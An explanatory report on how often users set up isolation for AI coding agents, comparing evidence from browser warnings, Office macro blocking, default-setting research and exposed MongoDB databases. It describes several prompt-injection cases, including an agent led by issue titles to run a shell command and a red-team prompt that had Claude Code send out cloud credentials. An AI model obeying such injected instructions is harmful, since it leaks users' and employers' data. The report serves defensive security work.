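# Whether Users Actually Set Up the Isolation That AI Agents Depend On

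## What it means to leave isolation to the user

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files or use online services. Many agents run on the user's computer with the user's permissions, so a mistaken or hijacked command can delete or leak anything the user could. The standard protection is isolation, a technical limit on what a program can reach, regardless of what it tries to do. Some agents start with isolation in place, while others leave the user to set it up.

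Pi, an open-source coding agent, leaves isolation to the user. It has the same access to files and programs as the user who launches it, does not ask before every action, and has no built-in sandbox (an isolated environment with restricted access to files and network). Its developers say so plainly in their safety guide. They describe running the whole program inside a container, virtual machine or sandbox as "usually the strongest practical option", and their policy on security reports generally treats the lack of a built-in sandbox as out of scope.

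Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, applies its sandbox automatically under the default permissions, according to OpenAI's guide *Sandbox*. It can edit files and run routine commands in the project folder, but it has to ask before going further. To remove these limits, the user must choose the "danger-full-access" mode. So if someone installs both Pi and Codex and changes no settings, only Codex is confined.

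A default setting is the one that applies if the user does nothing. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 coding agents and sorted their security mechanisms by default. Of the 205 mechanisms confirmed to be present, 32 were always on, 64 were on but could be turned off, and 109 were opt-in, meaning off until the user turned them on. The opt-in count slightly overstates how much falls to the user, because 26 of those mechanisms are auto-approve modes, which remove protection and are safer left off. Excluding all auto-approve modes, 83 of 175 mechanisms are opt-in, or 47%.

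Leaving isolation to the user departs from an old rule of computer security, which Saltzer and Schroeder stated in 1975 as "the default situation is lack of access". *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes this rule and argues that coding agents routinely reverse it, since they get access to the user's files, credentials and network connection as soon as they are installed.

### How an agent works and what can confine it

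*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model reads the user's request and a list of available tools, then writes a tool call, such as a command to run. The software around the model executes the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete. This software, which also decides which calls may run, is the agent framework. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) calls it a harness and reserves "framework" for the libraries programmers use to build agents.

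The loop is vulnerable because web pages, files and command output enter the same stream of text as the user's instructions, and language models cannot reliably tell the two apart. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows them. Zhu and colleagues mention a case in which text in issue titles led an agent in a copy of the Cline project's triage system to run a shell command. Isolation limits what an agent can reach if it is hijacked or makes a mistake, whether or not the model notices the attack.

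The three main kinds of isolation differ in how much of the host computer the agent still shares. The important part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls every program's access to files, memory and hardware.

| Kind of isolation | How it works | What it stops | What still gets through |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Operating-system sandbox | The host's kernel applies a list of permitted files and network destinations to a program and everything that program starts | Writes outside the permitted folders, connections to unlisted servers | Whatever the list permits, often including reads of most files |
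| Container | A group of processes gets its own view of files and network but shares the host's kernel | Access to host files and processes that the user has not shared | Shared folders, keys passed in, permitted network traffic, attacks on the shared kernel |
| Virtual machine | A simulated computer runs its own kernel | The same, and a flaw in the inner kernel does not by itself open the host | Shared folders, keys passed in, permitted network traffic |

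The boundary also has to enclose the right things. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an optional built-in sandbox that covers only the shell commands the agent runs. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that the file-editing tools, and the add-on programs that connect the agent to other services, still run directly on the host. Even a correctly placed boundary can still let data out through the connections it allows. Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, once read a malicious file with instructions to upload the user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter let the traffic through because Cowork needs to reach Anthropic's servers to work.

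Stronger isolation usually takes the user more work to set up. Anthropic rates the setup effort as minimal for Claude Code's built-in sandbox on a Mac, medium or higher for a container, and high for a virtual machine. The exception is a virtual machine hosted by Anthropic, which does the setup itself and rates the effort for subscribers as none.

### Asking the user is a different kind of protection

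A permission prompt lets the user approve or reject a single action before the agent takes it, whereas isolation limits what the action can access while it runs. An agent can have both. Codex, for example, works freely inside its sandbox and asks for approval when it needs to go outside it.

How well a permission prompt protects users depends on how well they judge the request. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of these prompts. That figure alone proves little, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is probably harmless. The share of harmful requests that users approved would be more informative. Anthropic also says that users pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

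Some attacks also work by deceiving the user. In a security exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee a ready-made prompt, and the employee launched Claude Code with it. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repeats. A user who has just pasted in a set of instructions has little reason to refuse the steps they call for, and Anthropic concluded that the only protection would have been an environment that blocked the outgoing traffic and kept the credentials out of reach.

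### The steps between advice and protection

Where isolation is opt-in, four things have to happen before it protects anyone. The user must know of the risk, decide to act on it, configure the isolation correctly, and keep it on. The share of users who end up protected is then a product of conditional probabilities, where the bar reads "among those who":

P(protected) = P(know) × P(decide | know) × P(configure | know and decide) × P(keep | know, decide and configure)

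Research on ordinary computer security supports each factor. *The Security & Privacy Acceptance Framework (SPAF)* (Das, Faklaris and colleagues, 2022) reviews why people ignore expert advice and identifies three barriers: people are unaware of the threat or the remedy, unwilling to take the trouble, or unable to apply the remedy correctly. These match the first three steps. Opt-in rates can be low even for a well-known protection. The review reports that in early 2018, fewer than one in ten Google account holders had turned on two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login.

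Isolation for an agent is harder to set up than a login. To run Pi in the simplest container setup, a user writes a build file, builds an image from it, and starts the image with a command that shares the working folder and passes in the key for the model provider. The command in Pi's guide doesn't limit network traffic. If the user also shares the folder where Pi keeps its settings, the agent gets access to the user's stored credentials. Another setup moves only Pi's tools into a small virtual machine, but commands there inherit the host's environment variables, which can also contain keys. These mistakes may not produce an error message. Anthropic gives a similar warning about its standalone sandbox program, which starts even when its settings file is missing. In that case the program blocks the network and most writes, so the mistake errs towards safety.

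The fourth step gets less attention. *Examining the Adoption and Abandonment of Security, Privacy, and Identity Theft Protection* surveyed 902 US adults in 2019 about 30 recommended practices. People gave practices up when they found them inconvenient or of little value, or when they trusted their own judgement more. Some usually followed a practice but made exceptions that defeated its purpose. Practices that needed repeated interaction with a tool were less popular than those that ran automatically after setup. A container that the user has to start for every session looks more like the first kind, though the survey did not ask about agents.

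Now suppose, with numbers invented purely for illustration, that 80% of users know of the risk, half of those decide to act, 70% of those configure the isolation correctly, and 80% of those keep it on. Then

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.22

Out of 1,000 users, 800 know of the risk, 400 act on it, 280 set up isolation correctly, and 224 stay protected. No single step loses more than half of the remaining users, yet more than three quarters of the original group end up unprotected. Better warnings alone would not solve the problem, because if every user knew of the risk and nothing else changed, the protected share would rise only from 22.4% to 28%.

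Compare a sandbox that ships switched on, works for 95% of users, and annoys 25% of those into switching it off (again invented numbers):

0.95 × 0.75 = 0.71

For advice to protect as many users as the shipped sandbox, each of the four steps would have to succeed about 92% of the time. The sandbox would protect as few users as the advice only if 76% of all users switched it off.

Both factors in the second calculation reflect real difficulties. Codex's sandbox works on a Mac without setup, but on Linux OpenAI tells users to install an extra package first, and on Ubuntu 24.04 Codex may still warn that it cannot set up the sandbox until the user loads another security profile. Nanobot, a small agent that Pirch and colleagues tested, ships with its sandbox switched off because the sandbox runs only on Linux and the developers want the program to behave the same on every system. Users also have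 reasons to switch isolation off. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, blocking the network cut the success rate of attacks from 57.1% to 0.8%, but the share of checks on legitimate work that the agents passed also fell by 24.5 percentage points, almost entirely on checks that needed the network.

The product is a simplification. Each factor has to be conditional on the steps before it. If the people who try to set up a container are mostly the skilled ones, multiplying by the configuration success rate of all users would make the advice look less effective than it is. The chain also leaves out people who are protected without having decided anything, such as those whose employer gave them a virtual machine to work in. *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Cranor, 2008) traces a similar path from a security message to a person's behaviour, but cautions that people skip and repeat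 steps. Finally, a group's share of users can differ from its share of the risk. If the 25% who disable a sandbox are the ones who run agents all night, they account for far more than a quarter of the risk.

Cranor advised keeping people out of security decisions where possible, because well-chosen defaults may be better than what most people would configure. Pirch and colleagues likewise argue that security should not depend on the user's expertise. Some decisions may be better left to the user because they need knowledge the supplier lacks. OpenAI, for example, cannot know which servers a particular project has to contact. That justifies letting users widen an isolation boundary, but it is a weaker reason for shipping a product without one.

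### Whose behaviour, and out of how many

The four probabilities probably differ between users. Developers can usually read a shell command and may already use containers at work, so they have the best chance of configuring one correctly. They also have the most reason to want the agent to work unhindered. Most non-technical users cannot judge a command, which is why, according to Anthropic, Claude Cowork, built for office work, runs code in a virtual machine.

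In organisations with administrators, one person's decision can cover thousands of machines, so the administrator, rather than each user, has to know about isolation and decide whether to use it. However, Claude Code can enforce only its built-in sandbox, through centrally managed settings. A team can add a container to its shared code, but using it is optional because Claude Code also runs outside it, and preventing that requires separate device-management software. Administrators may also have a reason to dislike isolation, because the virtual machine around Claude Cowork hides the agent from the monitoring software that many companies use to detect intrusions.

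Much of the available evidence consists of counts rather than shares of any of these groups. Researchers can scan the public internet and count exposed instances, which are copies of a service that anyone online can reach. To turn that count into a rate, they need the total number of installations, which often nobody knows for free software that people download and copy. If a scan found 30,000 exposed copies of some agent (an invented figure), that would be 30% of 100,000 installations but only 1% of three million. The first rate would suggest that the advice had failed badly, and the second that nearly everyone had avoided this particular mistake. Popularity figures can't replace the number of installations. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, had about 366,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2026, but a star is a bookmark, and people can star a program without installing it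 or install it without starring it. Google could report its two-factor rate because it has records of every account.

Without the total number of installations, trends are unreliable too. If exposed copies double while installations quadruple, the exposure rate has halved. An exposure count also covers only whether outsiders can reach an agent, so it doesn't measure isolation, which limits what the agent can access. An exposed agent may be running inside a well-built virtual machine, and a scan would normally miss an unsandboxed agent on a laptop behind a home router.

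## Security warnings in browsers and Office

Web browsers largely avoid this counting problem because they can record each security warning they display and whether the user overrides it. Researchers can then calculate the click-through rate, which is the share of displayed warnings that users override. These warnings also resemble an agent's permission prompts, since in both cases someone in the middle of a task has to decide whether to stop because of a danger they may not understand.

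The studies cover three kinds of warning. Phishing warnings appear for sites that imitate real ones to steal passwords, and malware warnings for sites that try to install harmful software. Certificate warnings appear when the browser cannot use a site's digital certificate to confirm that it has a private connection to the right server. Phishing and malware warnings are nearly always correct, but certificate warnings often have an innocent cause, such as a site owner's configuration mistake.

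### Laboratory studies

Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You’ve Been Warned*, recruited 60 people for what looked like a study of online shopping. Participants bought cheap items from Amazon and eBay and then checked their email, where they found a message from the researchers threatening to cancel an order unless they followed a link. The link led to a fake login page. How many people entered their details there depended on the warning:

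| Warning | Participants | Entered their details |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Firefox, interrupts the user | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, interrupts the user | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, small dialog box | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 |

The dialog box worked no better than no warning. It could take five seconds to appear, and any typing in the meantime dismissed it, so six of the ten people missed it at least once. The groups were small, and the researchers assigned people by the browser they already used, not at random. A result of zero out of 20 is also consistent with a true rate above one in ten. But the difference between the warnings that interrupted people and the one that did not is too large to attribute to chance.

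Certificate warnings did worse. In *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues asked 100 people to look up information and showed them certificate warnings on the way. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013), which reviews the experiment, reports that 90% of participants overrode the warning on a bank's website in Firefox 2, 55% in Firefox 3 and 90% in Internet Explorer 7. The rates were only slightly higher on a university library's website, at 95%, 60% and 100%.

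### What people do with real warnings

Results like these gave security experts a low opinion of users. Akhawe and Felt checked that opinion against real behaviour, using reports that some people agree to send to browser makers. They collected data on 25.4 million warnings between late April and early July 2013.

| Warning | Click-through rate in Firefox | Click-through rate in Chrome |
| :- | :- | :- |
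| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people turned back at five of the six warnings. The Firefox certificate figure is the least reliable of the six because it comes from only 10,976 warnings, all shown to people running pre-release versions, while Chrome's certificate figure comes from 16.7 million warnings.

Better warnings probably account for part of the improvement on the laboratory results. Browser makers had replaced small dialog boxes with full-page warnings, sometimes in response to the same studies that found the dialog boxes inadequate. The laboratory setting also made people less careful. In a repeat of the Sunshine experiment, 46% of participants said they had overridden the warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. People take more care when they have something to lose. In another experiment,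 53% of all participants overrode a certificate warning on a bank's site, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did.

The field study could not distinguish real attacks from false alarms, so nobody knows how many of the 70% who overrode Chrome's certificate warning were in danger. It also covered only people who had agreed to share data. Akhawe and Felt suspected that such people worry less about privacy and override more warnings. If so, the true override rates would be lower.

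Chrome users overrode certificate warnings at twice the rate of Firefox users, partly because the rate counts warnings instead of people. Firefox remembered a user's exception, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Suppose someone encounters two sites with faulty certificates, leaves the first, and continues to the second on nine separate visits. In Firefox, that person sees two warnings and overrides one, a rate of 50%, while in Chrome they see ten and override nine, a rate of 90%.

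Chrome also refused to open some important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter, if their certificates failed the check. These refusals made up 20% of its certificate warnings, compared with 1% in Firefox, and the study left them out because they gave the user no choice. They were probably the warnings people would have been most willing to heed. Akhawe and Felt estimated that leaving them out could explain up to 15 points of the 37-percentage-point gap between the browsers.

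They were less convinced that extra clicks mattered. Firefox users had to click three times to get past a certificate warning, and Chrome users only once. For malware and phishing warnings, Chrome required more clicks than Firefox, but its users still overrode more warnings. Perhaps people decide once to proceed and then click as often as they have to.

The reason for a warning did affect whether users overrode it, at least in Chrome, which explained the problem on the warning page. Chrome users overrode 81.8% of warnings about an unrecognised certificate issuer and 57.4% of those about an expired certificate, so some people were reading the explanation.

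Technical skill did not reliably make people more cautious. Linux users overrode 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux gives no protection against handing a password to a fake site. People running Chrome's most experimental version overrode 54.8% of malware warnings, compared with 23.2% in the standard version. There were exceptions (Linux users were more careful than Windows users with Chrome's malware warning), and running Linux is only a rough sign of skill. Still, the developers who install coding agents resemble these users more than they resemble the average person online, so it would be unwise to assume that expertise will make them careful.

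### Making the safe choice the easy one

Google then redesigned Chrome's certificate warning. *Improving SSL Warnings*, by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, describes an earlier trial in which Chrome displayed a version of Firefox's warning. The share of people who chose not to continue to the site rose from about 30% to 44%, which suggests that design explained a third to a half of the gap between the browsers.

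Their version used plainer language, made the safe choice a bright blue button, and put the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". In mid-2014 they randomly assigned pre-release users to different versions of the warning, each of which appeared more than 4,000 times. Users turned back in 30.9% of decisions with the old warning, 32.1% with new wording in the old layout, and 58.3% with new wording in the new layout, so almost all of the gain came from the layout.

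After Google released the new warning to all Chrome users, the share who turned back rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised trial, but their results are consistent.

The new wording did not make people understand the danger much better. When the researchers asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email, 49.2% of those shown the new wording chose the right answer, up from 37.7% with the old. The question had only two options, so guessing would have done as well. Felt and colleagues had wanted users to understand the warning and regarded obedience as second best. More users obeyed without understanding much better, which is a better sign for safe defaults than for explanations. Users still overrode almost two in five warnings.

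### Habituation

People pay less attention to a warning as they see it repeatedly. This habituation seems to have caused much of the trouble with Internet Explorer in the shopping experiment. Half of the people who got its interrupting phishing warning said they had seen it before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group. Internet Explorer used a similar page for certificate problems, and several people, including one who said "Oh, I always ignore those," mistook the phishing warning for that page.

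In that experiment, Egelman and colleagues found that people who recognised a warning were less likely to read it in full (a correlation of −0.31) and more likely to ignore it (0.51). These correlations come from only 47 people, and they cannot prove that familiarity was the cause, because people who take more risks online may also see more warnings.

Brain imaging helps explain why people pay less attention to repeated warnings. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) repeatedly showed people security warnings inside a scanner that tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply on the second viewing and kept falling after that. The drop was smaller for warnings whose appearance kept changing.

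A familiar message takes less effort to recognise, so less brain activity does not necessarily mean a worse decision. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) therefore also studied behaviour in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. They first scanned people over a five-day working week and found that attention declined but partly recovered overnight. Then, in a three-week experiment, people installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. Participants heeded fewer warnings as the weeks went by, but the decline was much smaller among those whose warnings varied in appearance.

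Chrome's redesigned warning, however, worked as well after four months as in its first weeks, probably because users rarely saw certificate warnings. Most saw at most one a month, which gave them little chance to get used to the warnings and plenty of time to recover from any habituation. There were signs of habituation where a warning was common. In 2013, half of the people who overrode Chrome's most frequent certificate error did so within about 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates, a rarer error.

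Someone supervising a coding agent may see more prompts in an afternoon than a Chrome user sees certificate warnings in a year. Responses to a monthly browser warning are therefore a poor guide to how well people judge which of an agent's commands to approve. Researchers gave 1,053 testers that task in an experiment described below. Changing the look of each prompt might slow the decline in attention, but showing fewer prompts addresses its cause, which is how often people are asked.

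### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

Some people who override warnings may be making a sensible choice. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued this in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). Security advice takes effort from everybody, every day, but its benefit cannot exceed the harm that the few victims would have suffered. Herley imagined an attack that hits 1% of users a year and costs each victim 10 hours. Spread across all users and all days, the expected loss is

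0.01 × 10 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 365 ≈ 1 second per day

Advice that takes longer than a second a day to follow therefore wastes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

Estimates of phishing losses support the argument. Egelman and colleagues cite estimates that about 0.4% of people fell for phishing each year and that each victim lost $1,244, which gives an expected loss of about $5 per person per year. Herley valued users' time at $14.50 an hour, twice the US minimum wage. At that rate, $5 is equivalent to about 21 minutes a year, or 3.4 seconds a day, which is too little time for anyone to inspect the address of every page they visit.

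Full-page warnings, by contrast, appear so rarely that reading them takes little time. Someone who spends ten seconds on one certificate warning a month spends two minutes a year. The larger loss comes from giving up the page, and its size depends on whether the warning is accurate. A person who leaves a legitimate site because of an expired certificate loses whatever they came for, while leaving a phishing site means losing nothing of value. In the field data, people overrode certificate warnings far more often than the more accurate phishing and malware warnings, as Herley's account would predict.

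He went too far on certificates, though, when he wrote that he could find no evidence of a certificate error ever saving anyone from harm. Felt and colleagues point to real attacks that set off such warnings, including an alleged attack by Syria's telecom ministry on Facebook users and attacks in China on Google and GitHub users. For a dissident, one such warning could matter more than many years of false alarms, which an average over all users doesn't show.

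A weighing of risk and effort against benefit also cannot explain the redesign's effect. The new layout raised the share of people turning back by 26 percentage points, although the danger, the false alarms and the value of the page had not changed. It added one click, but that is little effort for anyone with good reason to continue. Many people must have had no firm view and taken whichever option looked like the normal one.

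The calculation is different again for isolation, because much of the effort comes at the start. Spending an hour to set up a container breaks even within a year if it removes a 1% chance of losing 100 hours of work that year. If the container slows the user down every day, Herley's objection applies again. His calculation also counts only harm to the user, and a hijacked agent with an employer's credentials can do most of its damage to other people. Isolation is therefore more valuable to society than to the person who sets it up, which is a reason to expect that too few people will do so.

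*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) makes a related argument about workplaces. It draws on interviews with 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security rules. The employees weighed the effort against the benefit to themselves and their employer. The paper concludes that each employee will put only a limited amount of effort into security. Once rules and interruptions have used up that effort, the employee stops fully following some rules, even ones that are reasonable on their own.

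Seventeen interviews can suggest such a limit but cannot measure it. In the browser data, people dealt fastest with the errors they saw most. That fits the idea of a limit, but it fits habituation equally well, and also the simpler possibility that people had learned which warnings were false. A good test would require more effort in one area, such as longer passwords, and look for carelessness in another. If the limit is real, an agent that asks about every harmless command leaves its user with less patience for maintaining the container.

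### Chrome asks less often, and asks everyone

With its latest change to Chrome, Google tries to respect this limit. HTTPS encrypts web traffic so that others on the network cannot read or alter a page, while plain HTTP does not. Chrome has labelled HTTP pages "Not Secure" for years. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, say the label was too weak because users overlook it, it never appears on pages that immediately redirect to another address, and it appears only after the connection has exposed the user's data.

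From 2022, Chrome users could turn on a setting that tries HTTPS first and asks before falling back to HTTP. In October 2026 Google announced that it had switched the setting on for everyone, having waited for website owners to move most traffic to HTTPS. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS's share of page loads in Chrome rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% by about 2020, then stalled.

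Even the last few per cent would have produced many warnings, so Google reduced the number in two ways. Chrome does not warn about private addresses, such as a home router's settings page. Trusted certificates for these addresses are hard to obtain, and only someone on the same local network could attack them. Once a user has allowed a site, Chrome also asks again only if the user has not visited it for at least two weeks. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Google's early results, which show that in a given week nearly 95% of desktop users see no HTTP warning and fewer than 1% see three or more.

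These figures measure how often Chrome interrupts people, not how often people continue to the site. But each user rarely sees a warning, which is the condition under which certificate warnings kept working. Chrome also now remembers exceptions, and its failure to do so in 2013 inflated its click-through rate.

The next change requires action from website operators. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), after 15 March 2027 Chrome will display a full-page warning on any site whose certificate depends on an older type of signing key, ECDSA P-256. Visitors cannot fix the certificate, but operators can prevent the warning by installing a new one, and the prospect of losing visitors gives them a strong reason to do so in time.

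### Office stops asking

Microsoft went further with Office and stopped letting users turn on macros in downloaded documents with one click. A macro is a small program stored inside a document. Office used to open downloaded documents with macros off by default, under a bar with an "Enable Content" button that turned them on. Attackers emailed documents that urged the reader to press the button, for instance by claiming that the contents would otherwise stay hidden.

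In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet (Wixey, *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images as macro usage*). The new message had no button for enabling them. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC Ireland, 2022) described a "Learn More" button that led to a page about the risks, with instructions for running the macros anyway. Users who needed a macro could still run it, but no longer by reflex, because they first had to save the file and remove the Mark of the Web, a tag that Windows attaches to downloaded files.

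Microsoft rolled back its macro block in July 2022, citing feedback, and later reinstated it. Many businesses use macros for ordinary work, and the block stops those macros along with malicious ones.

The main evidence on its effect comes from the email security company Proofpoint, whose *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that attackers' use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. That total combines modern macros with an older Excel type that Microsoft had said in October 2021 it would block. For the modern type alone, Computer Weekly reported just under 70 campaigns in October and just over 21 in June, a similar fall of about 70%.

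These figures describe attackers' choices, however, and don't measure how many users escaped harm. The period also ends before the July reversal, while the block was still reaching users, so some of the fall must have come from attackers preparing for a change they had read about. A single group can also shift the figures. Use of the older macros jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware sent more email that month. Still, criminals had little reason to drop a working method unless they expected it to stop working, and years of warnings on the "Enable Content" bar had not persuaded them to drop this one.

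Many attackers changed methods. Over the same months, Proofpoint recorded a rise of nearly 175% in campaigns using Windows shortcut files or container files (archives and disk images, not the containers that isolate programs). A downloaded archive got around the block because Windows put the Mark of the Web on the archive but not on the document inside it. Office therefore treated the extracted document as a local file and offered the old choice again. Attackers could also avoid Office entirely by packing a harmful program or shortcut into the archive.

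Macro campaigns fell 66% while campaigns using other methods rose 175%, so the total number of attacks fell only if the other methods started at less than about 38% of the macro total (0.66 ÷ 1.75). The block clearly made macros less attractive to attackers, but it is uncertain how much safer it made the average Office user. A sandbox that covers an agent's shell commands but leaves its other tools on the host gives attackers the same reason to switch methods.

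### How strong default settings are in general

Researchers have measured the pull of defaults in many fields, from pensions to organ donation. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. They compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out, and found an average effect of d = 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. The measure d expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations. For yes-or-no choices, a common conversion is

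ln(odds ratio) = d × π ÷ √3

The average effect of changing a default, d = 0.68, corresponds to an odds ratio of about 3.4. If 30% of users would switch on a protection themselves, about 60% would have it with the protection on by default. The same conversion gives d ≈ 0.63 for the redesign of Chrome's certificate warning, so changing the layout had about as much effect as the average change of default.

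The effects of defaults varied widely around the average. They were larger for consumer choices and smaller for environmental choices. Defaults also worked better when people took them as a recommendation or felt that they already owned what the default gave them.

The published studies may also not be a fair sample, because journals prefer striking results and studies that found little may never appear in print. This dispute became heated over nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented and include defaults. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.43, while noting signs of publication bias. *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data and estimated d = 0.04. In the example above, an effect of that size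 would raise the protected share from 30% to between 31% and 32%.

The correction weakens the evidence for defaults less than the title suggests. The average of 0.04 mixes defaults with reminders, labels and other mild measures, and the reanalysis was inconclusive for the group of nudges that includes defaults. Such corrections also rely on a model of which studies went unpublished, and these models are least reliable when true effects vary as much as they do here. The average of 0.68 is probably too high, but the evidence doesn't support replacing it with zero.

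Neither number can predict how many people would keep a sandbox switched on, because how long a safe default lasts will depend heavily on how often it interferes with legitimate work. Someone enrolled in a pension by default may not think about it for years, but a sandbox user has an immediate reason to turn it off each time it blocks a download.

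## Databases left open to the internet

Developers who set up a database face much the same temptation as that sandbox user. A database that accepts connections only from its own machine is safe from strangers, but an application on another server can't use it. Someone then has to loosen the setting, often while trying to get something else to work. The results are unusually easy to observe because anyone can scan the internet for open databases. MongoDB, Elasticsearch and Redis, three popular products, also moved to safer defaults after years of trouble, which allows some comparison of before and after.

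### How a database comes to be open

A server usually has several network addresses. One, called localhost or the loopback address, works only from inside the machine, while others connect it to a private network or the public internet. A database listens for connections on the addresses listed in its configuration. If the configuration lists only localhost, outside connections fail. If it lists 0.0.0.0, which stands for every address the machine has, the database accepts connections from any machine that can reach it.

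A database is open to everyone only if it listens on a public address, the firewall lets the traffic through, and it requires no password. Most cloud providers offer a firewall in front of each rented server, with rules that list which outside addresses may connect to which port (a numbered channel, such as 27017 for MongoDB).

Early versions of MongoDB and Redis listened on every address and required no password, so a firewall was their only protection. That could be enough in a company's own data centre. Paganini (2017), in *MongoDB improves security amid new wave of ransom-attacks*, called the old MongoDB default bad practice but not necessarily a significant risk behind a traditional firewall. Redis's creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez), made a similar assumption. He wrote in *Redis Security* that Redis normally had no untrusted users and that he wanted it to "just work" the first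 time someone started it.

On a rented server, "every address" often includes a public one, and the person installing the database may also set the firewall rules. antirez later described a typical mistake, in which someone rents a virtual machine, installs Redis, finds that they cannot connect to it, and opens the port to everyone. The user can then connect, but gets no warning that strangers can too.

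An open database can put the server at risk as well as the data. Redis's documentation warns that a stranger can empty the database with a single command. An attacker can also make Redis write a login key into the server's own files, and taking over a machine this way takes about five seconds, according to Rapid7's *NICER Protocol Deep Dive* (2020).

### MongoDB

In February 2012, a user named Roman Shtylman asked MongoDB to change which addresses its database listened on by default. The company took more than two years to do it, according to *It's the Data, Stupid!* by Shodan, a search engine for devices and services connected to the internet. From version 2.6 to 3.4, according to MongoDB's documentation, only the official packages for the main families of Linux listened on localhost by default. Databases installed another way still listened on every address.

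van Scheppingen, in *Secure MongoDB and Protect Yourself From the Ransom Hack*, recounts that Saarland University found around 40,000 easily accessible MongoDB servers in early 2015. In July of that year Shodan found nearly 30,000 that required no login and held 595 terabytes of data between them. About 40% ran version 1.8.1, which was already very old. Most were on rented cloud servers, and Shodan guessed that people were starting them from outdated disk images.

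Newer versions were exposed too. Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!* counted at least 35,000 exposed databases that December, and the most common version among them was the recent 3.0.7. Shodan concluded that many users were loosening the new default, or upgrading while keeping an old configuration file. Some copies of 3.0.7 may also have come from somewhere other than an official Linux package, and those never had the safe default.

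Criminals began to exploit these servers in large numbers on New Year's Day 2017. They found open databases through Shodan, connected without a password, deleted the contents and left a note demanding bitcoin. SiliconANGLE's *27,000 MongoDB database installations hijacked, held for ransom* (2017) reports 200 victims at first, 2,000 by 3 January, 10,500 by 6 January and 27,000 by 9 January. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) reported at least 29,000 the next day, and SecurityWeek's *MongoDB Tightens Security Amid New Database Attacks* puts the eventual total at more than 33,000.

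Estimates of how many servers were at risk varied widely. KrebsOnSecurity cited 52,000 publicly accessible databases, while SiliconANGLE cited up to 99,000. The Next Web's *MongoDB “ransomware” exists because people are bad at security* (2017) reported that the first 10,500 victims were about a quarter of all MongoDB databases on the internet, which implies a total of about 42,000. After ten days, the 29,000 victims were between 29% and 69% of the total, depending on the estimate.

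KrebsOnSecurity found that virtually nobody who paid a ransom got their files back. Rival gangs kept replacing one another's ransom notes, so victims could not tell who had their data, if anyone did.

Another wave of attacks followed in September 2017. That December, MongoDB announced that the local-only default applied to every copy, starting with version 3.6. The new version still did not require a password. Ottenheimer's *New MongoDB 3.6 Security Features* quotes the company's technology chief, Eliot Horowitz, as saying that MongoDB could not help people who turned on networking without authentication. He hoped that having to turn networking on deliberately would make them "think about it a little".

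Later counts are much lower. Security Affairs reported 8,946 MongoDB servers without authentication in 2021. In January 2026, *MongoDB Ransom Isn’t Back* (Morag, 2026) reported 3,100 completely open servers among more than 200,000 visible on the internet. That is about 1.5% of the visible servers, and 94% fewer than the 52,000 open in January 2017. Most people who put a MongoDB server on the internet now seem to restrict access to it, as Horowitz had hoped.

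The new default does not account for all of the improvement. The attacks gave administrators a strong reason to act, and MongoDB also sold a hosted version that it secured itself. Researchers also count different things. *Over 300,000 Internet-Exposed Databases Identified in 2021* (Dissent, 2022) relays a count by the security company Group-IB of 91,000 exposed databases of all kinds in the first quarter of 2022. If 31% of those were MongoDB, as Group-IB's breakdown suggests, there were about 28,000, three times the 2021 figure. Group-IB was probably including servers that strangers could reach but not log in to. Morag also gives no breakdown by version, so it is unclear how many of the 3,100 are old installations and how many are new ones whose owners undid the default.

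### Elasticsearch

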